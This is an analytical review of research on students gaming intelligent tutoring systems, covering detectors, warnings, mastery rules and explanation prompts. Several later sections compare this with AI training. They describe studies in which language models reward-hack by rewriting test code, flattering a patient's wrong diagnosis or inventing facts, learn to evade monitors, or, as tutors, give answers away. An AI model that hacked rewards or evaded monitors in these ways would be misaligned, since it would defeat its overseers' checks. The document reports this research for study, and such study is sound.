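A tutor's log records each answer and hint request and how long it took. Some detectors search the log for patterns that experts have written down. Huang and colleagues started from one that flags any run of actions matching one of 13 patterns of systematic guessing and hint abuse. Other detectors learn from examples. Observers note which students are gaming, researchers match the notes to the log, and an algorithm finds which features of the log predict what the observers saw.

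*Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Walonoski, 2006) describes a gaming detector for ASSISTments trained on 850 classroom observations. Walonoski took the logged actions around each observation, in windows from 30 seconds to six minutes, and calculated features such as the number of hints, the speed of the answers and the difficulty of the problems. A learning algorithm then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those features. One branch flagged students who had got few earlier problems right and were asking for many hints on questions with typed answers.

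In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe a detector that classifies each student action separately. It uses 26 basic features, including how long the action took, what kind of control the student was using and how many errors the student had already made on the same skill. It combines these classifications to estimate how much of the time each student games. The researchers trained it specifically to detect harmful gaming and measured how often it could distinguish a student who gamed harmfully from one whom observers never saw gaming. Guessing would be right half the time.

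| Students and lesson used for training | Students and lesson used for testing | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 students, scatterplots | 2003 students, scatterplots | 85% |
| 2003 students, scatterplots | 2004 students, scatterplots | 76% |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | 2004 students, scatterplots | 92% |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | 2004 students, geometry | 55% |
| 2004 students, geometry | 2004 students, scatterplots | 53% |

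The detector worked fairly well on new students, although the 2004 group gamed 88% more often than the 2003 group. On a new lesson it was hardly better than chance. The observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons, but the interfaces differed, so the same behaviour probably produced different log data. Such a detector needs new classroom observations for each lesson, which is a lot of work for a year-long course. Baker and colleagues suggested that covering a few lessons might be enough, if students who stopped gaming in those lessons didn't start again in others.

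The 13 expert patterns seem to carry over to other tutors better than a learned detector does, based on comparisons that Huang and colleagues cite. But the same patterns flagged the algebra student who was making sensible attempts on a menu. Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the human judgements behind such detectors. Two observers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, because each typically sees 20 seconds of work, or five actions in a log, and doesn't consider whether most students guess on that menu or whether this student gets the next similar step right.

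### What a false alarm costs

Most students aren't gaming at any given moment, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong most of the times it flags someone. Walonoski's observers coded gaming in only 19 of their 850 observations. His detector classified about 96% of observations correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would have classified 98% correctly.

The detector correctly classified about 98% of the observations without gaming but only 19% of those with it. Across 850 observations, that is about four correct flags and 17 false ones, so about four in five flags would have been wrong. Walonoski correctly noted that catching 19% of such a rare behaviour was still better than chance, but so many false flags make the detector a poor basis for interrupting students.

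Huang and colleagues warn that a tutor that interrupts productive students may impair their learning, lose their trust, and cause them to actually disengage. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the tutor responds. An unnecessary message takes a few seconds to read and may irritate the student, while a stuck student who loses access to hints may get no further. A designer with a weak detector should therefore choose a mild response, though students who really are gaming may find it easy to ignore.

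### Warnings about hints and guesses

In *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) tried pop-up warnings in ASSISTments. The learned detector wasn't ready in time, so they used two simple rules instead.

A student who answered a step wrongly three times in a row got one point on a guessing score. Once the student had three points from three different steps, their next answer set off a message about guessing. Requesting a bottom-out hint added a point to a separate hint score. At three points, the next hint request set off a message about hints, even if it was for the first hint on a new step. Each problem the student finished without guessing took a point off the guessing score, and the hint score worked the same way. The researchers worded both messages to avoid insulting or accusing anyone.

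The rules were crude. Neither took account of time, so a student who studied a bottom-out hint for a minute got the same point as one who clicked straight to it and copied the answer. Three honest mistakes counted as guessing, but a student who tried every option on a three-item menu got no points. The scores also fell slowly, so a student with eight points had to finish six problems properly before the messages stopped.

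Walonoski reports that, of 1,199 students, 31% received at least one message about guessing and 19% at least one about hints. He and Heffernan estimated that only 5–15% of ASSISTments students gamed. That estimate may be too low, since observers miss some gaming, but many of the messages probably went to students who just found the problems hard.

| | Stop-hinting message | Stop-guessing message |
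|---|---|---|
| Times the message fired | 1,664 | 2,262 |
| What students usually did next | Requested another hint (about 88%) | Made another attempt (about 92%) |
| Students who received at least one | 236 | 375 |
| Same response after a student's first message | About 71% | About 78% |

Walonoski and Heffernan concluded that students mostly ignored the messages. They may well be right, but the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A student who takes a warning about guessing seriously should stop, think and then answer, and the log records that answer as another attempt. About 45% of the attempts that followed the stop-guessing message were correct, so some of those students may have done what it asked. The time they took before answering would help to show whether they did, but the published counts give only the type of action.

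The hint figures have a similar problem, because a stuck student who closes the box still needs the hint. In Walonoski's data, 148 of the 236 first warnings about hints came just after the student had answered correctly or started a new problem. These students were asking about something they had only just reached. Some were no doubt going straight to the bottom-out hint again, but others may not have known how to begin, in which case asking for help was sensible.

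Students also seem to have taken more notice of their first warning than of later ones. This doesn't show that they got used to the messages, because a student who changed course after one warning would have received few others. The overall percentages therefore come disproportionately from students who kept triggering the rules. A better test would have run the rules for all students, hidden the warnings from half of them, and compared what the two halves did after triggering a rule.

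### A graph of the student's actions

Walonoski and Heffernan had higher hopes for a graph that stayed on screen throughout the lesson and showed each action as a coloured dot on a timeline. Correct answers were green, ordinary hints yellow, and wrong answers and bottom-out hints red. Bottom-out hints appeared at the bottom of the graph and correct first attempts at the top. A guessing student produced a long string of red dots with an occasional green one. Hint abuse looked like a row of yellow dots, a sharp drop to red and then a jump to green as the student entered the answer the hint had given.

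The graph needed no detector because it appeared for everyone, and whoever looked at it could judge whether a student was gaming. Walonoski and Heffernan argued that warnings and delays could start an "arms race", in which students learn to game the countermeasure, and could penalise students working honestly. They expected the graph to avoid both problems because it didn't change how the tutor worked. They compared it to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

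The graph could help with students who, as Baker observed, resume gaming once the teacher leaves. With the graph on the screen, the teacher could return ten minutes later, point to a cluster of red dots and ask what had happened. The student might have been gaming or might never have understood the topic, and either would be useful for the teacher to know.

Eight of the ten teachers who answered a survey agreed that the graph would reduce off-task behaviour, which in the survey included unnecessary hints and guesses. Their suggestions included changing the graph's background, which raised concerns about racial bias because it turned from white to black as the student's accuracy fell. The researchers didn't survey students.

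Students probably still had something to exploit, though. The graph was a measure on public display, like the Skill Meter that students in Pittsburgh competed to fill. A student could get a row of green dots by copying from a neighbour. A student who needed help might also avoid asking for it because a yellow or red dot would stay on the screen. Walonoski and Heffernan don't report either problem, but they didn't look for them.

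### Switching the interventions on and off

To find out whether any of this reduced gaming, Walonoski and Heffernan planned to compare classes that had only the warnings, only the graph, both, or neither. They could not carry out this plan because schools started at different times and some teachers asked for the graph in classes that weren't meant to have it. Sixty-three classes had both interventions, seven had neither, four had only the graph, and none had only the warnings.

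The researchers therefore reversed the settings in some classes after students had used the tutor for one to five sessions. Classes with both interventions lost them, and classes with neither received both. The researchers dropped sessions shorter than 20 minutes, which removed the entire graph-only group. The table shows the average gaming score per day for the remaining students.

| Interventions | Students | Before the switch | After the switch | Change |
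|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, then off | 70 | 3.62 | 0.80 | −2.82 |
| Off, then on | 57 | 6.24 | 1.78 | −4.45 |

Gaming fell sharply in the first group after the interventions stopped, though it should have risen if they had been reducing it. Gaming scores fell further in the group that gained the interventions, but the difference between the two changes was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

Even that difference depends on whether the drop in gaming is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The students who gained the interventions started with much higher gaming scores, so their scores had further to fall. As a percentage, gaming fell by 71% among these students and by 78% among those who lost the interventions, which slightly favours removing them.

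Walonoski and Heffernan suggest that students in the first group may have learned not to game and continued to avoid it after the warnings were turned off. The guessing scores make this hard to believe as the whole explanation. The first group's average total guessing score fell from 6.7 with warnings to 0.06 without them, and the second group's fell from 11.6 to 0.05 after the switch. Students also used the tutor for fewer days after the switch, but that can't account for a fall of about 99%. If learning were the whole explanation, students in the first group would have had to keep gaming while they received warnings, then stop almost completely once the warnings ended.

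More likely, something else changed at about the same time, such as the problems the classes were working on. To separate such a change from the effect of the interventions, the researchers would have needed some classes that had the interventions throughout and others that never had them. Even then, they couldn't have told whether the warnings or the graph made the difference, because the classes got both at once.

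Another weakness of the outcome measure was that Walonoski and Heffernan scored gaming with the same rules that triggered the warnings. Suppose a student learns that three wrong answers in a row trigger a warning and starts asking a neighbour after the second. Their guessing score drops to zero, although they may have learned no more than before. If researchers use one rule both to trigger a response and to judge whether it worked, they can't tell whether a student has stopped gaming or is just avoiding the rule.

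Walonoski had planned to judge the interventions with his learned detector, which would have kept the two jobs separate, but he considered it too unreliable. The experiment also didn't test learning. Walonoski and Heffernan's abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it says their results suggest that combining interventions is "effective". Huang and colleagues later cited the paper as evidence that interventions aimed at gaming can reduce it, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they can.

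### Scooter the Tutor

*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2006) introduced Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog that gave students a reason to care whether the system detected gaming. Scooter looked angry when the detector found gaming, and gave students extra exercises on the material they had bypassed.

The exercises had two possible benefits: they reduced the time students saved by gaming, and they gave students another chance to learn what they had skipped. The second benefit would matter most to students who gamed the steps they found hardest. The exercises also made false alarms less harmful, since a wrongly flagged student got some extra practice and kept access to hints.

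Observers saw 18% of the students with Scooter gaming, compared with 33% of those without it (p = 0.07). The difference is encouraging, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly one percentage point more gaming with Scooter to 31 points less. The two groups did not differ in how much they learned overall, and the researchers found no benefit tied to Scooter's displays of anger.

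The exercises looked more promising. Students who received the most exercises gained 46 percentage points from pre-test to post-test, while comparable students who gamed gained about 20. An extra 26 points would be a very large benefit, but it might not show up in the overall result. If a quarter of the students with Scooter got that benefit and the rest got none, the group's average would rise by only six or seven points, which a small study could easily miss.

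But this comparison isn't randomised. The researchers decided which students worked with Scooter, but the number of exercises each student got depended on the student's behaviour. To receive many, a student had to keep setting off the detector even when Scooter, the on-screen dog, looked angry. Students who gamed a tutor without Scooter faced no such discouragement, so they may have differed from these students even if their pre-test scores or amounts of gaming were similar. Some of Scooter's students may have stopped gaming early and received few exercises, while similar students in the other group kept gaming.

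Students had to work through enough of the lesson to receive many exercises, and the quickest or most persistent might have learned more anyway. The eight frequent gamers in the 2004 classroom study gained 36 points without Scooter. That is a small group, but their result suggests that gains of this size can vary a good deal for other reasons.

A fairer comparison would give exercises to a random half of the students the detector flags. Researchers could also use information from before the lesson to predict which students would be flagged often, then compare those students across the two groups. Vanacore and colleagues later did something similar when they estimated how much students with delayed help would have gamed.

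Baker's group measured gaming better than Walonoski and Heffernan had, because they did not judge Scooter by the same detector that triggered its responses. An observer could notice gaming that the detector missed, and the tests measured learning separately. The classroom results are uncertain mainly because they are imprecise, whereas a fall in the detector's own count would have been hard to interpret no matter how large the study was.

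### Penalising hacks during AI training

AI developers can respond to a monitor more directly, by lowering the reward for any answer it flags. Xiaomi's grader, for example, removed the reward from solutions that depended on leaked answers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how well such penalties work. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks that it could hack. In a programming task, it could replace the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat, it could earn some reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess at the diagnosis. When writing short biographies, it could add impressive details that weren't true.

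Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor. One was a larger language model that read each answer and scored it for signs of hacking. The other was a probe, a small program that looked for such signs in the internal activations of the model being monitored. They set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest answers in a set of test cases.

For the programming task, they also simulated monitors with known error rates by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. With a 90% accurate monitor, the average reward was 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The honest figure is this low partly because the model solved only about 35% of the problems when it tried, and partly because the monitor wrongly penalised a tenth of its correct solutions. False alarms in training therefore reduce the reward for honest work, and if the problems are hard enough,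 hacking can still earn more on average.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a warning might fail where an extra exercise could work. Suppose a student can game a step in 10 seconds or work through it in 60. If gaming triggers a pop-up that takes two seconds to close, gaming is still much faster. If the detector catches half of all gamed steps and assigns a one-minute exercise each time, a gamed step takes 40 seconds on average, which is still faster than working through it. If the detector catches nine in ten, the average rises to 64 seconds and gaming no longer saves time. These numbers are invented, and a student may care more about effort than time, but the penalty and the detector's accuracy have to be considered together.

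With real monitors, simple penalties failed to prevent reward hacking in most training runs on the programming task. After training with the language-model monitor, Qwen3-4B solved the problems only slightly better than it had at the start, and far worse than a version trained without the loophole. Models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. Wong and colleagues got better results with redesigned monitors in the medical and biography tasks, where some versions brought hacking back down to its level before training. They also found that easier training problems reduced hacking.

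The AI researchers could be fairly sure of these results because they did not use the monitor in the final assessment. They had built the tasks, so they could check directly whether an answer used the loophole, and they also tested the trained models with the loophole closed. Tutor researchers can likewise give students written tests, but they cannot directly check whether a student who made four quick errors was guessing or confused.

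A penalty during training also lacks the second half of Scooter's response, the supplementary exercise. Lowering the reward makes a hack less likely but doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem it avoided. The closest equivalent to the exercise would be to give the model a similar problem straight away with the loophole removed.

### Did students learn to avoid detection?

When Baker and colleagues tested their detector on new students and lessons, they warned that it would "quickly become ineffective" if the tutor's response gave students an incentive to game it. They had already watched students teach each other new ways of gaming, so one student's discovery could spread through a class. Walonoski and Heffernan were similarly concerned about an arms race, which was one reason they built the graph.

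Neither the warning experiment nor the Scooter study appears to have tested directly whether students switched to forms of gaming that the software missed. The warning experiment couldn't have done so, because its score counted only the gaming that its rules detected. The Scooter study also used observers, who might still have seen gaming that the detector missed, so such a switch would not necessarily have lowered the share of students seen gaming. But a drop in that share doesn't show whether the students who continued had found a way round the detector.

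To test this, researchers could have observers record which students game the tutor over several months, and check what share of them the detector also flags. If students are learning to avoid detection, that share should fall in classes where the detector triggers a response and stay about the same where it runs silently. The study would have to be large, because at a rate of 18%, a group of 50 students would include only nine seen gaming, too few to show a gradual change in that share.

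Students also get much less practice at evading a detector than a model does. In the programming task, each of Wong and colleagues' training runs lasted 400 steps with 256 attempts per step, which gave the model more than 100,000 chances to learn what would get past the monitor. The students whom Walonoski and Heffernan warned about guessing received an average of about six messages each. If few of them worked out the three-error rule, they may just have had too little time, and more students might work it out in a class that used the same detector all year.

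## Changing what counts as success

A designer can change a tutor's measure of success so that students who haven't learned a skill find it harder to meet, whereas delays and warnings leave the measure unchanged. The tutor might give suspicious answers less weight, require more correct answers, or require other evidence, such as an explanation or a correct answer several weeks later.

### Discounting answers that look like guesses

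Standard Bayesian Knowledge Tracing uses one guess probability for every right answer on a skill. A student who types an answer after 40 seconds of work gets the same credit as one who picks it from a menu in one second. In 2008, *More Accurate Student Modeling Through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, by Baker, Corbett and Aleven, proposed contextual guess and slip estimation, which gives each action its own guess or slip probability. For the exact formulas, the corrected version is the one to use, because their *Erratum* reports the same small typo in three of them.

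The method has to learn to recognize guesses, but a tutor's log doesn't record which answers were guesses. The student's next answers provide some evidence. With the parameters from the earlier worked example, a right answer on the first step has a 34% chance of being a guess. By Bayes' rule, that chance rises to 96% if the student gets the next two steps wrong and falls to 8% if the student gets both right.

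Baker, Corbett and Aleven labelled each action in old records using the two actions that followed it. They then fitted a model that predicts the label from features of the action itself, such as how long it took and how well the student had done on the skill before. This model doesn't need the later actions, so a tutor could apply it as soon as the student answers.

The table shows how much the guess probability matters for a student who starts with a mastery estimate of 0.30 and gets one step right. The other parameters are the same as in the worked example.

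| Guess probability for this action | Effect on the odds of knowing the skill | New mastery estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (for example, a typed answer after some thought) | Multiplied by 18 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 (the fixed value in the worked example) | Multiplied by 4.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 (for example, a quick pick from a short menu) | Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.45 |

The contextual model predicted students' later answers in the tutor better than earlier versions of knowledge tracing did. But later research found that it was worse at predicting their scores on a paper test after the tutor, which matter more to a designer worried about gaming. The model may have predicted answers in the tutor better because students choose them from the same menus, with the same hints available. A model can predict those answers well by learning how students behave in the software, but that behavior may be a poor guide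 to what they can do on paper.

Students could also learn to disguise their guesses. If quick answers earn less credit, a student can wait ten seconds before guessing. The developers fitted the model to records of students who had no reason to do this, so its accuracy might fall once its estimates affected students' credit.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't change the behaviour of a student who only wants to finish and can click through the assigned problems whether the estimate is 0.45 or 0.90. In a Cognitive Tutor, a low estimate does delay the student, but only until promotion. The measure will affect such a student only if it determines when the work ends.

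### Several right answers in a row

*Theory and Practice* (Xiong, 2017) describes "skill builders" in later versions of ASSISTments, which are sets of problems on a single skill. By default, a student masters the skill by answering three problems in a row correctly. Xiong cites research that found this rule simple but effective. If a hint request breaks the run, a student who clicks to the bottom-out hint on every problem will never finish.

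A student can still get three right by luck. The table gives the average number of problems needed to complete a run, assuming the answers are independent.

| Rule | Student who is right 90% of the time | Guessing between two options | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in a row | 2.3 | 6 | 20 |
| Three in a row | 3.7 | 14 | 84 |
| Five in a row | 6.9 | 62 | 1,364 |

A student who guesses on two-option menus, taking five seconds per guess, would meet the three-in-a-row rule in just over a minute on average. Requiring five in a row would raise that to about five minutes, while adding only three problems for the student who is right 90% of the time. The best rule therefore depends on the question format, and three in a row is probably enough for typed answers, which are harder to guess.

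In the worked example, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing also requires three right answers from the start. A counting rule, however, goes back to zero after any error, even if the student has just got two problems right. Under knowledge tracing with the example's parameters, a student who makes an error at that point needs only two more right answers to pass 0.95, because the earlier ones still count. Knowledge tracing can also use a higher guess probability for menus, whereas a simple count treats every question alike.

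Requiring longer runs of correct answers does little to stop students who memorise answers, because they aren't relying on luck. If a set recycles ten problems, a student can open the last hint on each, write down the answers and then get any number in a row right. Some of the Kupei pupils did something similar once questions began to repeat. Skill builders avoid this trick because they contain many problems with similar structures but different answers.

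The similar structure leaves another shortcut, though. After reading one full solution, a student may be able to substitute the new numbers into the same procedure three times. Three right answers within a few minutes could therefore be the beginning of real learning, or they could be like the second height question in the algebra lesson, where students repeated what they had just done and forgot it by the next problem.

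Stricter rules can also discourage honest students. *When the Finish Line Moves*, a study of immediate corrective practice in ASSISTments, suggests that extra practice within an assignment may make students less persistent because the end feels further away than they expected. This is a hypothesis, but a designer would have reason to test it before requiring five correct answers in a row instead of three.

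### Asking students to explain their steps

A student can also get an answer right for a bad reason. In geometry, students often assume that two angles are equal because they look equal in the diagram, and on many problems this happens to work. A tutor that checks only the size of the angle will accept the answer.

*An Effective Metacognitive Strategy* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2002) reports two classroom experiments with a Cognitive Tutor that tested whether students learn with more understanding if they have to explain their steps. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes the second experiment in detail.

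One group used the standard geometry tutor. The other group also had to name the theorem behind each step, by typing it or choosing it from an on-screen glossary. The glossary stated about 25 theorems in full, with an example of each. The tutor marked the theorem names right or wrong, gave hints about them on request, and required students to get them right before the next problem. Both groups spent the same total time, so the students who explained their steps completed fewer problems.

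The pre-test and post-test had three types of question:

- Some asked for an angle or other quantity, as in the tutor. The two groups did equally well on these, although the explaining group had practised only half as many.
- Others asked for the reason behind an answer. The explaining group improved more.
- In a third type, the problem did not give enough information to work out the answer, and students had to recognise this. The explaining group improved more here as well.

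The questions with missing information give the best evidence that the explaining group understood the material better. That group had practised naming theorems, so it was likely to do somewhat better on the reason questions anyway. Neither group had practised recognising missing information, and a student who trusts the look of the diagram will often give a number even when the problem doesn't give enough information to find one.

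A student could still game the explanations by trying the 25 theorems in turn, which would take 13 attempts on average, or by asking for hints. Koedinger and colleagues say they measured what students learned about geometry but not their metacognitive behaviour, so the test scores don't show how often students gamed the explanations. If some did, the explanations still helped the group as a whole.

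Students avoided the work most clearly in another version of the tutor, which asked them to explain in their own words but gave no feedback on the explanations. They largely ignored the prompts and wrote few good explanations. When a later version gave feedback through a dialogue program, students learned to explain better, with no loss in problem-solving skill. A tutor that requires explanations seems to need to check their quality too, or students will treat them as a formality.

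Language models now make that check easier. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation in a calculus tutor. The 92 participants, recruited online, each had 60 minutes of practice. A control group only solved problems. A second group also chose the reason for each answer from a menu with one correct principle and two misconceptions. A third group wrote a short explanation, which a language model graded on a four-level scale.

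| Group | Participants | Average problems completed | Gain from pre-test to post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 29 | 58.9 | 9.4 points |
| Menu | 35 | 43.8 | 5.9 points |
| Written explanation with feedback | 28 | 16.9 | 9.3 points |

The differences in learning were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues had expected the written explanations to help most on problems with missing information, similar to those in the geometry study. On these problems, the writing group's explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the control group's (p = 0.030). But the writing group's advantage in choosing the right answer to these problems was not significant (p = 0.183), and the menu group had no significant advantage on either measure.

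The main result is harder to interpret because the language model that scored the final explanations had also marked the writing group's practice. These participants had spent an hour learning what it accepted, so they may have understood the calculus better or become better at writing for that grader. Scores from human graders who didn't know each participant's group would help to tell which had happened.

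Participants could also complete both formats with little effort. In the menu format, they could try all three options in turn. In the written format, the tutor displayed a model explanation after two unsuccessful attempts, much like a bottom-out hint. In an example screen from the paper, the first attempt reads "Because it is what it is", and the third repeats most of the model explanation's opening sentence. Chen and colleagues didn't measure gaming, so it isn't clear how many real participants copied the explanation.

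### Retesting after a delay

A student who repeats a procedure from a minute ago, or copies an explanation from the screen, may not be able to do the same next week. The Automatic Reassessment and Relearning System in ASSISTments tests for this by setting a new problem, without the tutor's help, some time after a student masters a skill. A student who gets the problem wrong has to relearn the skill with the tutor.

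The evidence that this helps is mixed. ASSISTments' *Students Retain Math Skill Mastery Through Reassessment and Relearning* summarises a randomised trial with 97 eighth-grade students at a suburban Massachusetts school. After practising every skill to mastery, the students did better on those the system had retested, and students with low pre-test scores benefited most. The summary gives no effect sizes. *Facilitating Mathematics Education Through Automatic Reassessment and Retesting*, an undergraduate project that also involved eighth-graders and may describe the same trial, reports significantly better retention than with mastery practice alone.

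A thesis, *Effectiveness of the Automatic Reassessment and Relearning System* (2021), describes an experiment in which 50 geometry students practised eight skills to mastery, then had reassessment and relearning assignments on half of those skills. Tests after three and nine weeks showed no significant difference in retention. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is a reason to doubt the claim in *ASSISTments Efficacy Trial* that trials have shown the system can "reliably" improve long-term performance.

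Any benefit from retests could also have more than one cause. Retests give students extra practice after a gap, and Xiong says the designers built the system around the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study. Students could therefore remember more even if nobody had gamed the original problems. To find out whether retests discourage gaming, researchers would need to check whether students game less during the first round of practice when they know a retest is coming.

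There is some reason to doubt that they would. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes an argument by Roll and colleagues that students may prefer an immediate right answer to a larger benefit later. A student who wants to finish tonight may not care much about extra work in three weeks. A student who does care can game the retest too. With one problem per skill, a guess on a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of passing, and students who take the test at different times can share answers. The retention trials weren't designed to measure guessing or answer sharing.

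### Hidden tests for AI systems

In AI training, the closest counterpart to a retest is a hidden test, which the model can't see while it works. Suppose a coding model has to write a program that identifies prime numbers, and the visible tests check 7, 9 and 11. The model could pass by storing those three results in the program. A hidden test that uses other numbers would catch this, just as a new problem catches a student who memorised the old answers.

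Hiding the numbers doesn't help if the model can rewrite the testing code, as the Qwen model did in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. The test also has to run somewhere the model can't reach. The classroom equivalent is a retest without hints or access to the answers stored in the problem history.

Developers have to decide whether the hidden tests affect the reward. If they use them only to evaluate the finished model, the tests reveal hacking but don't reduce it, much as a better mastery estimate has no effect on a student who only wants to finish. Including them in the reward changes the incentives. Suppose storing the visible answers always passes the visible tests but passes the hidden ones 5% of the time, while an honest attempt passes both 35% of the time. If the reward depends only on the visible tests, the hack is rewarded every time and the honest attempt 35% of the time.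 Requiring both sets lowers the hack's rate to 5%, so the honest attempt is rewarded more often.

Once the hidden test is part of the reward, though, the model is training against it. Over many thousands of attempts, it may find answers that pass for the wrong reasons, even if it never sees the questions. Khalifa and colleagues could trust their second score partly because they never used it in training. A developer who rewards a model for passing one hidden test therefore needs another to judge the result, and a school that gives credit for a retest would need a separate exam to find out how well this worked.

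### Separating the useful part of a reward

A test requires someone to specify right answers in advance. For tasks such as writing a helpful reply, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to raise the reward model's score. If people tend to prefer longer replies, the language model may learn to pad its answers.

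Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, tried to divide such a reward into a legitimate part and an exploitable part. Their method starts by working out what the training rewarded. They collect replies to the same prompts from the model before and after training, then reconstruct the reward R from the change:

R = log(probability of the reply after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

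A reply that training made more likely gets a higher reconstructed reward. The researchers can't calculate the constant directly, so they train a network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also contains four replies from the earlier model. The constant is the same for every reply in the set, so it cancels out.

They then break the network's score into contributions from many features, such as unnecessary caveats or repeated statements. To find the exploitable ones, they compare each feature's average contribution on known hacks with its contribution on ordinary replies:

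H = (average on hacks − average on ordinary replies) / standard deviation on ordinary replies

The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on the hacks and its H is above 2. Suppose caveats usually add 0.10 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but add 0.30 on hacked replies. Their H is 4, so the method flags them. A feature for useful information might add 1.0 normally and 1.1 on hacks, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its H is 0.25, so the method keeps it even though it adds more to the score than caveats do.

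Finally, the researchers train the model again with a corrected reward. The simplest version leaves out the flagged features, and another subtracts them as a penalty. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the true reward, leaving the features out cut the gap between the proxy and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.62, and the penalty cut it to 0.41. The penalty also reduced excessive caution, a separate problem. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

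The reconstruction isn't exact. Beigi and colleagues say in their introduction that its correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their results show rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. More fundamentally, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can't be expected to find an exploit that nobody has noticed.

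Contextual guess and slip estimation similarly lets a tutor count right answers as evidence of skill while discounting those that look like guesses. Training on a corrected reward changes the model itself, but a lower mastery estimate changes only the tutor's record of the student, who may not care about it.

### When the tutor is the one in training

The tutor can also exploit a measure. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu et al., 2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to tutor mathematics, with another language model playing the student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried to solve the problem, and the tutor earned more reward the more often the student succeeded.

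With only this reward, the tutor's easiest strategy is to give the answer away. The researchers therefore had language-model judges check whether the tutor had revealed the solution or taught badly in some other way. Each conversation the judges rejected reduced the tutor's reward by the same amount, which the researchers could adjust.

The size of the penalty determines which strategy earns the tutor more reward. Suppose the simulated student succeeds 95% of the time when the tutor reveals the answer and 60% of the time when it guides well. With a penalty of 0.2, revealing the answer earns 0.75, still more than the 0.60 for guiding. With a penalty of 0.5, revealing the answer earns only 0.45. These figures are invented, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off. Larger penalties made the tutor give away fewer answers, but the simulated student's success rate improved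 less.

The lower success rate isn't necessarily a loss, because the simulated student was solving the same problem it had just discussed and could copy the answer if the tutor had stated it. Its success is therefore a proxy for learning with much the same weakness as completed problems in a tutor. A better reward might use a new problem that requires the same skill, though real students would still have to take a later test to show whether they had learned it.

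## Redesigning lessons and teaching students to use help

A student who games a tutor because the lesson is confusing will still be confused after the designer slows the hints, adds a warning or demands another right answer. Some researchers therefore tried to address the causes of gaming by changing the lessons or teaching students to use help better.

### Why students game some lessons more than others

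Redesigning a lesson can reduce gaming only if the lesson affects how much students game. In *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues compared how well the lesson and the student each predicted the amount of gaming. In a middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55% of the variation and the student 16%. In an algebra tutor, each explained 18%. The researchers still consider the lesson the better predictor there, because the lesson model used 21 parameters and the student model needed 58 to do as well.

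To find out what the heavily gamed lessons had in common, a team of six, including three tutor designers and a maths teacher, listed 79 ways in which Cognitive Tutor lessons can differ. Some concern difficulty, such as the average error rate. Others concern the hints, the screen layout, or features that affect how easy the lesson is to game, such as the number of options in a menu. The list also covers whether the problems involve fantasy, such as being a rock star, or things the students may never have come across, such as dog sleds.

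The researchers recorded these features for the algebra lessons and used a detector to estimate gaming across about 1.2 million student actions. They also grouped the features into six factors, each made up of features that tend to occur together. One factor explained 29% of the differences in gaming between lessons. The lessons with more gaming tended to have:

- the same number standing for two different things in a problem
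- toolbar icons with no obvious meaning
- more hints about abstract principles
- hints that did little for students' later performance
- no hints such as "try a larger number"
- little text beyond what the maths required

Most of these features could make a lesson confusing, and the last could make it dull. Lessons with "try a larger number" hints had less gaming. This is surprising because the team had listed such hints among the design choices that make gaming easier, as they tell a guessing student which way to guess next. Perhaps a student who knows which way they went wrong can still work out the answer. Lessons whose last hint gave the answer had more gaming, as expected, but that link was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

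Students also gamed more when it was unclear where to start the first problem, and less in lessons that consisted only of solving equations. Together with the factor, these two features explained 56% of the differences in gaming between lessons. Baker's *Using educational data mining to design tutor lessons* describes this as almost six times better than any earlier model based on specific differences between students, which would put the best of those models at around 10%.

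The lesson features explained 56% of the differences in gaming between lessons, but in the algebra tutor, the lesson explained only 18% of the variation in how much each student gamed in each lesson. The features therefore account for roughly 10% of that variation, while the student's identity explained 18%. The features explained more of it than the student traits that researchers had measured, such as attitudes to computers, but students also differed in ways that nobody had measured.

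Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues reported in *Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"* (2009) that students gamed lessons without problem stories more than lessons with them, but they later found an error in their analysis. Among lessons with some text, less text was associated with more gaming, but students gamed lessons with no text less than this pattern would predict. A designer who relied on the original result might have added stories to equation exercises that most students were already working through properly.

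### Seventy-nine features and 21 lessons

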